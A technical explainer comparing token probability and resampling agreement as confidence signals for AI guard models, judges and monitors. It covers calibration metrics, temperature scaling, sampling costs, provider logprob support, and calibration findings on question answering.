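# Resampling agreement and token probability as confidence signals in AI safety judgments

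## Two ways to read how sure a model is

Language models now make many small decisions that the safety of other AI systems depends on. They decide whether a prompt asks for something harmful, which of two answers is better, whether a chatbot has refused a request, and whether a software agent is misbehaving. Each decision produces a verdict, which is either a short label such as "unsafe" or a score. Some verdicts are wrong, so a system that blocks a user or halts an agent because of a verdict needs an estimate of how likely that verdict is to be wrong.

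Two estimates of a model's confidence are common. Token probability, also called logit-based confidence, is the probability that the model assigns to the word carrying its verdict. The agreement rate, also called self-consistency, is the share of repeated runs of the same judgment that produce the most common verdict. The two are interchangeable only under certain conditions. Developers rarely publish how good either estimate is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public documentation of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no figures on how well confidence matches accuracy.

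Suppose a user types "How do I open a locked car without the key?", which a locked-out driver or a thief might ask. A guard model reads the prompt, together with a list of forbidden content, and writes one word, "unsafe". Just before writing it, the model assigned a probability of 0.70 to "unsafe", 0.26 to "safe", and a little under 0.05 to all other words combined. Rescaling the probabilities of the two labels to sum to 1 gives "unsafe" a token probability of 0.73. The same model then judges the same prompt twenty times with random sampling switched on. It answers "unsafe" fifteen times and "safe" five times, so the agreement rate is 0.75.

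Guard models label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually so that a chatbot's operator can block the unsafe ones. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early guard model that labels both. Judges are language models that score or compare other models' answers. A reward model also rates answers but outputs only a number, which developers use to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. A monitor, which can be a language model or a fixed rule, watches an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs on a computer, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

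### From logits to a token probability

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it first computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To get the token probability of a verdict, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use the same formula but let the sum run over the allowed labels only. With two labels it shrinks to

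$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

so only the difference between the two logits matters. In the car example the logits are 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73.

Sampling temperature is a number $T$ by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. The software then draws the next token at random from the resulting probabilities. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$ the 0.73 rises to 0.88, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 0.62. As $T$ approaches zero the model picks its top token every time, so twenty runs would return the same verdict even if the top two tokens were almost equally likely. An agreement rate therefore means little without the temperature that produced it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature always makes a single choice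 among labels more uncertain. They also warn that this can fail for longer text, which involves many such choices in sequence.

The probability of a verdict may be split across separate tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes", so *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the spelling variants among the top candidates before comparing "Yes" with "No". *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) ends the model's input with the opening of a form field, so that the next token should be a label, and takes the logits there. If the model first writes a reasoning chain, the text in which it works towards a verdict, the paper takes the logits at the end of the chain, and the resulting probability applies only to that chain. Both methods require access to the logits, which some closed models do not provide, as Liu and colleagues point out.

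### Running the judgment again

The agreement rate needs only the text that the model writes. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, define it as

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(a_i = \hat{a})$$

where $K$ is the number of runs, $a_i$ is the verdict of run $i$, and $\hat{a}$ is the most common verdict. The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

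Methods that compare several outputs typically take 10 to 20 times the computation of a single judgment, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's tests of 5 to 30 runs, 10 runs at a temperature of 0.7 worked best for judges that reason before answering. Agreement scores are also coarse, since five runs on a two-label task can produce only 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

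There are several ways to resample a judgment, and disagreement between runs means something different in each. The simplest way keeps the model and the prompt fixed and changes only the random draw. Disagreement then reflects how the model spreads probability over the labels.

Another kind of resampling rewords the prompt. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) put the same safety question to seven models that read both images and text, using 15 wordings but keeping the task and the two labels fixed. For a given input, the standard deviation of the unsafe probability across wordings averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the test set. A score of 0.73 under one wording could easily be 0.5 under another. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most. Repeating a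 single prompt would not have revealed this variation, because each repetition starts from the same probabilities. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) rewords the text under judgment instead of the instructions, and reports that Llama Guard 3's safety scores shift when a reply's wording changes but its meaning does not.

Resampling can also use more than one model. Several different models can judge the same input, though they may agree on the same mistake if they learned from similar data. A developer can also build a bootstrap ensemble by training several copies of a model, each on a different bootstrap redraw of the training set. This requires a separate training run for each copy. A bootstrap redraw of a training set of 10,000 examples is a random draw of 10,000 from that set with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. Disagreement among the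 copies shows how much a verdict depends on which examples happened to be in the training data.

"Bootstrap" can also mean a way to put error bars on a test result. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which concerns automated marking of student answers, redraws its test data 1,000 times, student by student, and calculates a 95% interval from the spread of the results. This involves no retraining, and the interval describes the uncertainty of a test score, not of any single verdict. Del and colleagues use the word even more loosely, for drawing small groups of runs without replacement from ten stored runs per question.

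A third option, besides token probability and agreement, is to ask the model to write out how confident it is, such as "80% sure". This verbalized confidence takes little compute and works on closed models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that for models trained to follow instructions, it sometimes matches accuracy better than raw probabilities do, but it is sensitive to how the prompt asks for it. Chegini and colleagues found that on several of their datasets for detecting unsafe text or made-up facts, verbalized confidence caught nothing when they limited false alarms to 1%, while token probability did substantially better.

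### Calibration and ranking

Such comparisons depend on what "better" means, because a confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration measures whether the scores match how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Ranking quality depends only on whether correct verdicts get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find its errors.

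The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists eleven guard models whose ECE, averaged over seven test sets, ranges from 0.09 to 0.26. One known fault of ECE is that its value depends on where the bins begin and end. Another is that a constant score, which does not distinguish between inputs, can get a lower ECE than a useful score. Weng and colleagues found that giving every input the same unsafe probability, 0.403, produced a lower average ECE on both of their test sets than averaging the model's scores over all 15 wordings.

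The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The score combines calibration with the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones, so a change in it could come from either or both. Negative log-likelihood, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident errors much more severely.

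A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Safety work often pairs an unsafe input with a safe one instead and uses the probability that an input is unsafe as the score. The two versions measure different things, so their values are not comparable.

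AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day and flags 10% of them blocks 100,000. Chegini and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They raise the threshold until at most, say, 1% of safe inputs are flagged, then measure the share of unsafe inputs that the model still catches. Saturation, the crowding of scores at 0 and 1, is especially harmful to this measure. If 3% of safe prompts score exactly 1.0, the only way to keep false alarms under 1% is to flag nothing. An agreement rate from five runs can easily have this problem.

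The accuracy-rejection curve suits systems that can pass a case to a human. It shows how accuracy on the remaining verdicts changes as the system sets aside more of its least confident verdicts.

Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment, while Chegini and colleagues base their argument on recall at strict thresholds. The disagreement probably depends largely on how the confidence score will be used. A filter with an adjustable threshold needs a good ranking, but a system that weighs the chance of harm against the downside of blocking a user needs the score itself to be accurate.

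### Ten verdicts and two scores

A made-up example shows how far the two properties can diverge. A guard model labels ten prompts "unsafe". Human reviewers agree on seven and find the other three harmless. Each verdict has two confidence scores.

| Prompt | Really unsafe? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 2 | yes | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 3 | yes | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 4 | yes | 0.76 | 0.98 |
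| 5 | yes | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 6 | yes | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 7 | yes | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 8 | no | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 9 | no | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 10 | no | 0.62 | 0.90 |

We calculate ECE with two bins, 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1.00. With Score A, five verdicts fall in the upper bin (prompts 1 to 4 and 8), with an average confidence of 0.82. Four of the five are right, so the gap is 0.02. The five in the lower bin average 0.64 and three are right, so the gap is 0.04. Each bin holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.03. With Score B, all ten verdicts fall in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.955 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.255, about as bad as that of the worst guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*.

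A 1% false-positive limit allows no false alarms here, because the table has only three harmless prompts. Score A's highest value, 0.90, is for a harmless prompt, so the threshold must be above 0.90 and catches none of the seven unsafe prompts. With score B, the threshold must be just above 0.95, and it still catches six of the seven, a recall of 86%.

Every verdict in the table is "unsafe", so the confidence in each verdict equals the unsafe probability. The two differ for "safe" verdicts. If a "safe" verdict has an unsafe probability of 0.1, the ECE uses a confidence of 0.9, while the recall calculation uses the 0.1.

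### Temperature scaling

Score B has a fault that temperature scaling can easily repair. This method divides the logits by a fixed number $T$, as sampling does, but it does so to correct the reported confidence and involves no randomness. The developer chooses $T$ after training, normally as the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a separate set of labelled examples. A value above 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident model. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back at least to a test of calibration that Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks by showing that adjusting this one number could greatly improve calibration. On one image classifier, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

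Temperature scaling cannot change how prompts rank on a two-label task, because the scaled unsafe probability, $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/T})$, rises with the logit difference $\Delta$ at any positive temperature $T$. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also stays the same, provided that the operator adjusts the threshold to match the new scores. A filter left at its old threshold of 0.96 might flag nothing.

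A hand-picked $T = 4$ changes score B's 0.99 to 0.76 and its 0.90 to 0.63. The next table compares the new scores with the original scores and a constant 0.7.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Score B, $T = 4$ | Constant 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.255 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
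| Recall with no false alarms | 0% | 86% | 86% | 0% |
| Accuracy after setting aside the four least confident | 83% | 100% | 100% | 70% on average |

The constant has the lowest ECE and a better Brier score than both original scores, which is a reason not to rely on either metric alone. More than half of the scaled score's remaining ECE of 0.04 comes from one verdict, at 0.76, that fell just inside the upper bin. With only ten verdicts, accidents of this kind largely determine the result.

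With three or more labels, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature, which is true for two labels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a counterexample with three labels, where one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The top label's probability is 0.576 for the first input and 0.512 for the second at $T = 1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T = 3$, so the order flips.

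They expect such flips to be rare, so new information helps a badly ordered score more than rescaling does. In their image-classification tests, temperature scaling improved calibration but left error filtering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reordered the predictions and produced the largest gains.

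## When agreement and token probability measure the same thing

In the locked car example, the guard model's "unsafe" verdict had a token probability of 0.73 and an agreement rate of 0.75. The difference is sampling noise. When a model writes its verdict as a single token at a temperature of 1, each run samples from the distribution defined by the logits, so the agreement rate only estimates a probability that can be computed directly from them. This no longer holds when the model reasons before its verdict, because each run then has its own token probability.

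### A verdict of one token

Let $p$ be the token probability of "unsafe". Each run returns "unsafe" with probability $p$, so the share of "unsafe" votes in $n$ runs averages $p$. Its standard error, the typical distance from $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and ten runs, the standard error is about 0.145, so a share of 0.6 or 0.8 would not be unusual. A single call that returns the token probability gives exactly 0.7, whereas voting would need 2,100 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.01. The developer also has to discard any run that returns neither label, which is equivalent to rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to 1.

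The agreement rate is also biased upward in close cases, because it counts whichever verdict turns out to be most common. If $p$ is exactly 0.5, the agreement rate averages 0.69 over five runs and 0.62 over ten. The share of "unsafe" votes doesn't have this bias, so it is the better number to put a threshold on.

This assumes that the software samples from the unaltered probabilities, but often it doesn't. At a temperature of 0.7, a token probability of 0.7 becomes 0.77, so the share of votes converges on 0.77, not 0.7, as runs are added. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* explains that the software adds tokens in order of probability until their sum reaches a chosen value, and ignores the rest. With top-p at 0.95, a "safe" label with a probability of 0.03 is never drawn, so every run returns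 "unsafe" even though its token probability is only 0.97. Google Cloud also warns that a little variation remains possible at a temperature of 0, but this variation doesn't estimate $p$.

### A verdict after a reasoning chain

Suppose now that the model first writes a reasoning chain $r$ and then its verdict. The token probability at the end depends on the chain, so call it $q(r)$. Averaged over all the chains the model might write for an input $x$, the probability of "unsafe" is

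$$\mu = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, q(r) = \mathbb{E}[q(r)]$$

The share of "unsafe" votes estimates $\mu$. The token probability from one run is $q(r)$ for the chain sampled in that run, and it can be far from $\mu$.

Suppose a model produces ten chains about the locked car. In seven, it concludes that the user may be a thief, with a $q$ of 0.99 each time. In the other three, it concludes that the user has lost a key, with a $q$ of 0.02 each time. A developer who runs the model once sees either 0.99 or 0.02, and both look like near-certainty. If each chain counts as one vote for its more probable label, the vote share is 0.70. The average of the ten token probabilities is 0.699.

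So there are two ways to estimate $\mu$ from the same ten runs. One counts the verdicts and the other averages the token probabilities, as some trained verifiers do. Both are right on average, and their variances show how much the second adds. A single vote is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{vote share}) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}, \qquad \text{Var}(\text{averaged probability}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]-\mu^2}{n}$$

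Subtracting the second from the first cancels $\mu^2$ and leaves

$$\frac{\mu - \mathbb{E}[q^2]}{n} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{n}$$

because $\mu$ is $\mathbb{E}[q]$. The quantity $q(1-q)$ is the randomness left in the verdict once the chain is finished. Votes include that randomness and averaged probabilities remove it. Neither method removes the variation between chains.

The gain is therefore large when the chains leave the verdict uncertain and tiny when they determine it. The table compares three cases with $\mu$ of about 0.7 and ten runs each.

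| Values of $q$ | Standard error of the vote share | Standard error of the averaged probability | Votes needed to match ten probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 (no chain) | 0.145 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.8 in half the runs, 0.6 in the rest | 0.145 | 0.032 | 210 |
| 0.99 in 70% of runs, 0.02 in the rest | 0.145 | 0.141 | 11 |

In the last case $q$ is saturated, and reading ten probabilities adds about as much information as one extra vote. Guard models that reason first are prone to this because their chains often end by stating the conclusion, which the verdict token then mostly repeats. A probability of 0.99 after one such chain is hardly more informative than the word "unsafe" alone.

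The same algebra applies to reworded prompts, with the wording in place of the chain. Weng and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 in the probability across wordings. With that spread and an average probability of 0.5, matching the precision of the averaged probabilities would take roughly 3 to 10 times as many votes, so the logits are well worth reading in this case.

### Estimation error and model error

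With enough runs, both estimates converge to $\mu$, the model's own average judgment, which may be wrong. In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the error from using too few runs and the error in $\mu$ itself. They study tasks such as maths problems, where a model writes many reasoning chains and the developer picks the answer with the most support, but their decomposition applies to verdicts too.

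Let $p$ now be the probability that a run ends in a particular answer, and $\hat{p}$ an estimate of it from $n$ runs. Let $I$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Provided that $\hat{p}$ is right on average, the expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}-I)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}-p)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(p-I)^2}_{\text{model error}}$$

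For self-consistency, $\hat{p}$ is the vote share and the estimation error is the variance from before:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p-I)^2$$

If $p = 0.7$ and the answer is correct, the model error is 0.09 and sampling error from ten votes adds 0.021, for a total of 0.111. A hundred votes reduce the total to 0.092. If the answer is wrong, the model error is 0.49, and going from ten votes to a hundred reduces the total from 0.511 to 0.492. More samples never reduce model error. If a guard model misinterprets a piece of slang and calls a harmless prompt unsafe in 95% of runs, a thousand runs will measure that rate precisely but won't correct the mistake.

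Zhou and colleagues then analyse a score they call perplexity. It is built from the probability of the whole chain, word by word, and is a different thing from $q$, the probability of the verdict once the chain is complete. If a chain $t$ has probability $p_t$, its score is $p_t$ when at least one of the $n$ runs produces it, and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error is

$$(1-p_t)^n\, p_t\,(2I-p_t) + (p_t-I)^2$$

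The factor $(1-p_t)^n$ is the chance that none of the $n$ runs produces the chain. It shrinks exponentially with $n$, whereas the variance of a vote share shrinks only as $1/n$. But the model error is typically larger, because many chains can lead to a correct answer and each has a low probability. The first term is negative for a wrong chain, because a chain that no run produces is scored 0, which improves the result when the chain is wrong.

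Their hybrid, perplexity consistency, adds up the probabilities of all the distinct chains in the sample that lead to the same answer. If $k$ different chains lead to that answer, they give its error as

$$\alpha^n p\,\big(2I-(1+\alpha^n)p\big) + (p-I)^2, \qquad \alpha = 1-\frac{p}{k}$$

The second term is the same model error as for voting, and the first again shrinks exponentially. (With $k = 1$ the hybrid and the single-chain score are the same estimate, yet the two published formulas differ by $\alpha^{2n}p^2$. The difference does not change the argument about speed.)

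How fast $\alpha^n$ shrinks depends heavily on $k$. Take $p = 0.7$ and a thousand equally likely chains that lead to "unsafe", so that each has a probability of 0.0007. Ten runs might include seven of them, and their probabilities add up to about 0.005, far below 0.7. If each "safe" chain is just as likely, rescaling the two sums to add up to 1 gives 0.7 again, which is the vote share. The hybrid can improve on voting only if runs repeat the same chains or if more probable chains are more often correct. Zhou and colleagues show that the exponential advantage disappears for answers with very low probability. Their full method therefore starts by fitting two overlapping distributions to the chain probabilities and discarding the chains that more likely belong to the lower one.

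They tested it on four sets of maths problems with InternLM2-Math-Plus, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many samples each method needed to match the best accuracy of plain voting.

| Problem set | Plain voting | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 128 | 48 |

The saving is at least 50% on every set, but much of it depends on discarding the improbable chains. Without that step, the hybrid saved nothing on MathOdyssey and OlympiadBench. On AIME, the paper reports that it still saved 50%, but lists its accuracy as 9.0%, compared with 9.4% for voting.

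The full method was only slightly better calibrated than voting, with an average ECE of 12.4% compared with 13.4%. Perplexity alone had an average ECE of 73.1%. Its answers were right only 22% of the time, so its average confidence must have been close to 95%. Confidence that high fits the usual definition of perplexity, a per-token average, better than the product in the formula, which would be almost zero for a long chain.

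The halved sample count may not carry over to safety verdicts. Maths problems have many possible wrong answers, and these models solved few of the hard problems, so finding the best-supported answer took dozens of runs. A verdict with only two possible labels usually needs fewer runs. The method also requires the probability of every token in the chain, which most closed models don't provide.

### How much a count can show

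The share of "unsafe" votes in $n$ runs can take at most $n+1$ values, which matters most at strict thresholds. If the model calls a harmless prompt "unsafe" with probability 0.9, the prompt gets ten "unsafe" votes out of ten 35% of the time. If 5% of harmless prompts are like this, about 1.7% of all harmless prompts receive the maximum score, too many for an operator who allows 1% false alarms. When the model gives its verdict without a chain of thought, the token probability for these prompts is 0.9, so a threshold of 0.95 would let them all through.

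Unanimous votes are also weaker evidence than they look. If the model would give the other verdict in a fraction $d$ of runs, the chance of $n$ unanimous votes is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $d$ gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$d_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With ten unanimous votes, the bound is 26%, so a model that changes its verdict in a quarter of runs could plausibly produce ten identical verdicts. The bound falls to 14% with twenty unanimous votes and to 3% with a hundred. Showing that the model changes its verdict in under 1% of runs takes about 299 unanimous votes. For larger $n$, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

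Even then, the bound covers only how often the model contradicts itself. It places no limit on how often the model is wrong.

### Calls, tokens and waiting time

If the interface returns token probabilities, getting one takes no more compute than producing the verdict. An agreement rate requires repeated runs, and the compute they take depends on how the developer makes them and how long the chain is.

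Ten separate calls cost ten times as much as one, but there are two ways to pay less for reading the same prompt repeatedly. Some interfaces can return several candidate answers to one request, and Google Cloud then charges for every candidate's output but only once for the input. Providers can also cache a prompt, which means they store their processing of it and reuse it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, storing a prompt for GPT-5.6 costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and later reads are discounted. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce the same rate for recent Gemini 4 models from January 12, 2027. These models cache automatically, but only when the prompts share an opening of at least 4,096 tokens.

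In this example, a 5,000-token prompt contains a safety policy and a conversation to judge. We assume that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and that an input token read from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price. The costs below are in units of the price of one uncached input token.

| Arrangement | One-token verdict | 500 tokens of output, including a chain |
|---|---|---|
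| One call | 5,005 | 7,500 |
| Ten separate calls | 50,050 | 75,000 |
| Ten calls with a cached prompt | 10,800 | 35,750 |
| Ten candidates from one call | 5,050 | 30,000 |

Sharing the prompt makes ten votes fairly cheap when the model answers without a chain of thought, but one token probability then gives exactly the agreement rate that the votes estimate. The votes add real information when the model writes a chain of thought first. Ten votes then cost four to five times as much as one call, because the prompt discount doesn't cover the text the model writes. Longer chains bring that ratio closer to ten.

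Early stopping also reduces the number of runs. A system could make three runs, accept the verdict if they agree, and go on to ten if they don't. If the model gives one verdict 95% of the time, this takes four runs on average. But when the system stops early, it gets a less precise estimate of how firm the verdict is, because three unanimous votes are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 63%.

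Runs can happen in parallel, but the system has to wait for the slowest one. If 5% of single runs take longer than four seconds, a batch of ten will include at least one that slow 40% of the time. Parallel calls can also miss the cache, since the first call has to store the prompt before the others can read it. Google Cloud charges half price for deferred calls, which it aims to complete within 24 hours. That delay could be acceptable for a weekly audit of an agent's logs, but not for a filter in front of a chatbot.

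### Which interfaces return token probabilities

The choice between resampling and token probability often depends on whether the model's provider makes token probabilities available. Providers usually return them as logarithms, called "logprobs", and several have withdrawn this output from their newer models.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs requests, and the temperature and top-p settings, whenever the model reasons before answering. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who wants token probabilities from OpenAI must therefore use a model with reasoning turned off, and may then compare an exact $p$ from that judge with a vote share from one that reasons.

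Models that officially support token probabilities may not return them in every case. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. They received the probability of the chosen token, but some models returned server errors when asked for two or more alternatives. The chosen token's probability is nearly enough for a two-label verdict, since the other label normally has most of the remaining probability. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted a confidence signal for classification labels found that the logprobs were empty when the model had to answer in a fixed JSON format, which many automated systems use.

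Google promoted logprobs, then withdrew them from its Gemini 3.x models. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced them on its Vertex AI platform and suggested "confident classification" as a use. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but the two newer models did not. A reply confirmed that this was intentional for the 3.x models. The reference for Google's older interface, generateContent, still lists the settings, so the documentation alone could mislead a developer. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a user who moved to the newer Interactions API reported finding no equivalent settings. That interface is now Google's default, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface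 for Gemini models and agents*, though the older one still works.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs as ignored in requests and always empty in responses. The interface also limits each request to one answer, so ten votes take ten requests.

Providers have also restricted resampling. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells developers who move to Gemini 4 to remove temperature, top-p and any request for more than one candidate, which rules out the cheapest option in the cost table. The guide explains that the 3.x models manage their own sampling, so developers cannot tell exactly what distribution the votes come from. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and any top-p value other than 0.99. Their votes should therefore come close to the unaltered probabilities,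 except that a verdict token with a probability below 1% may never appear. In that case, no number of votes could distinguish a probability of 0.995 for the leading verdict token from one of 0.9999.

| Model and interface | Token probabilities | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | only with reasoning off |
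| Claude 4.7 and later, OpenAI-compatible interface | no | fixed at 1 and 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.x | no | deprecated |
| Open-weight model on TGI | yes | operator's choice |

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid most of these restrictions. An operator can run one on TGI, a server program from Hugging Face, and get the log-probability of each output token by enabling one option, according to a reply in the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*. TGI can also list the most probable alternatives at each step, though it does not normally return the logits of the whole vocabulary. The list is enough for a verdict with two labels if both labels appear in it.

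## Question answering: does agreement or probability track accuracy?

Only a test against known answers can show how often a confident judgment is correct. Researchers have mostly run such tests on trivia, science and maths questions, where a program can check each answer. The results depend heavily on how developers trained the model and on whether it reasons before it answers.

### Grouping answers by meaning

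Unlike a one-word verdict, the answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token represents the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. For most maths answers, a program extracted the final result. For trivia, a second language model extracted a short answer from each response and decided which answers matched. The answering model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, so it measures agreement in meaning rather than exact wording.

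The Apple team tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (factual questions) and SimpleQA (harder factual questions). Some models were base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text, and others were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. The models answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after a reasoning chain. The two model types and three answer formats made six combinations, and the team ran more than 650 evaluations across them.

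| Response style | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | well calibrated | often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Full sentence | well calibrated | often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Reasoning chain (maths only) | underconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Size had little effect on calibration in base models that answered directly. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, because their answers were wrong more often but also varied more.

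### Why a base model's agreement can match its accuracy

This result is surprising, since nobody trains a base model to report confidence in the meaning of its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the training text. Suppose that on questions where the largest group has a share of 0.7, its answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this share is

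$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the share to 0.6, this part of the loss would fall to 0.673. The relative probabilities of the phrasings within the group could stay the same, so the rest of the loss would not change. An overconfident or underconfident model can therefore reduce its loss just by adjusting its confidence, but a calibrated model cannot.

The model writes one token at a time, however, so it has to spread the adjustment over the whole response. Let $c$ be the share of the largest group, and let $g$ be the probability that the response will end up in that group, given the text so far and a candidate next token. To multiply the probability of every response in the group by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescale, the model must change each next-token probability as follows:

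$$p'(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g\big]$$

Going from 0.7 to 0.6 requires $e^{\tau}$ to be about 0.64. If the largest group is "Paris", starting with the token "Paris" makes $g$ almost 1, so that token's probability falls by 14% after rescaling. Starting with "It's" leaves $g$ at 0.7, so the probability of "It's" does not change. Starting with "Lyon" makes $g$ almost 0, so the probability of "Lyon" rises by a third.

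The model needs $c$ before it writes anything, because $c$ determines the size of the adjustment. So it can achieve the easy reduction in loss only if it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, which doesn't require identifying the right answer.

This argument is a conjecture with experimental support, and only part of it is proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They also prove that a small circuit on top of the model could make the adjustment if it had access to $c$ and $g$, but not that training would find such a circuit. They assume that pretraining finds every easily learned reduction in loss. Earlier theoretical work proved a weaker version of this claim.

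One experiment tests the conjecture directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and all three response styles, the team trained a small add-on to produce the model's distribution of final answers on GSM8K without writing out the usual response. Where the add-on came close to the true distribution, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did worst for the reasoning chains and for the smallest model's full sentences, and calibration was also poor there. The experiment covers only 15 combinations of model and response style, all from one model family.

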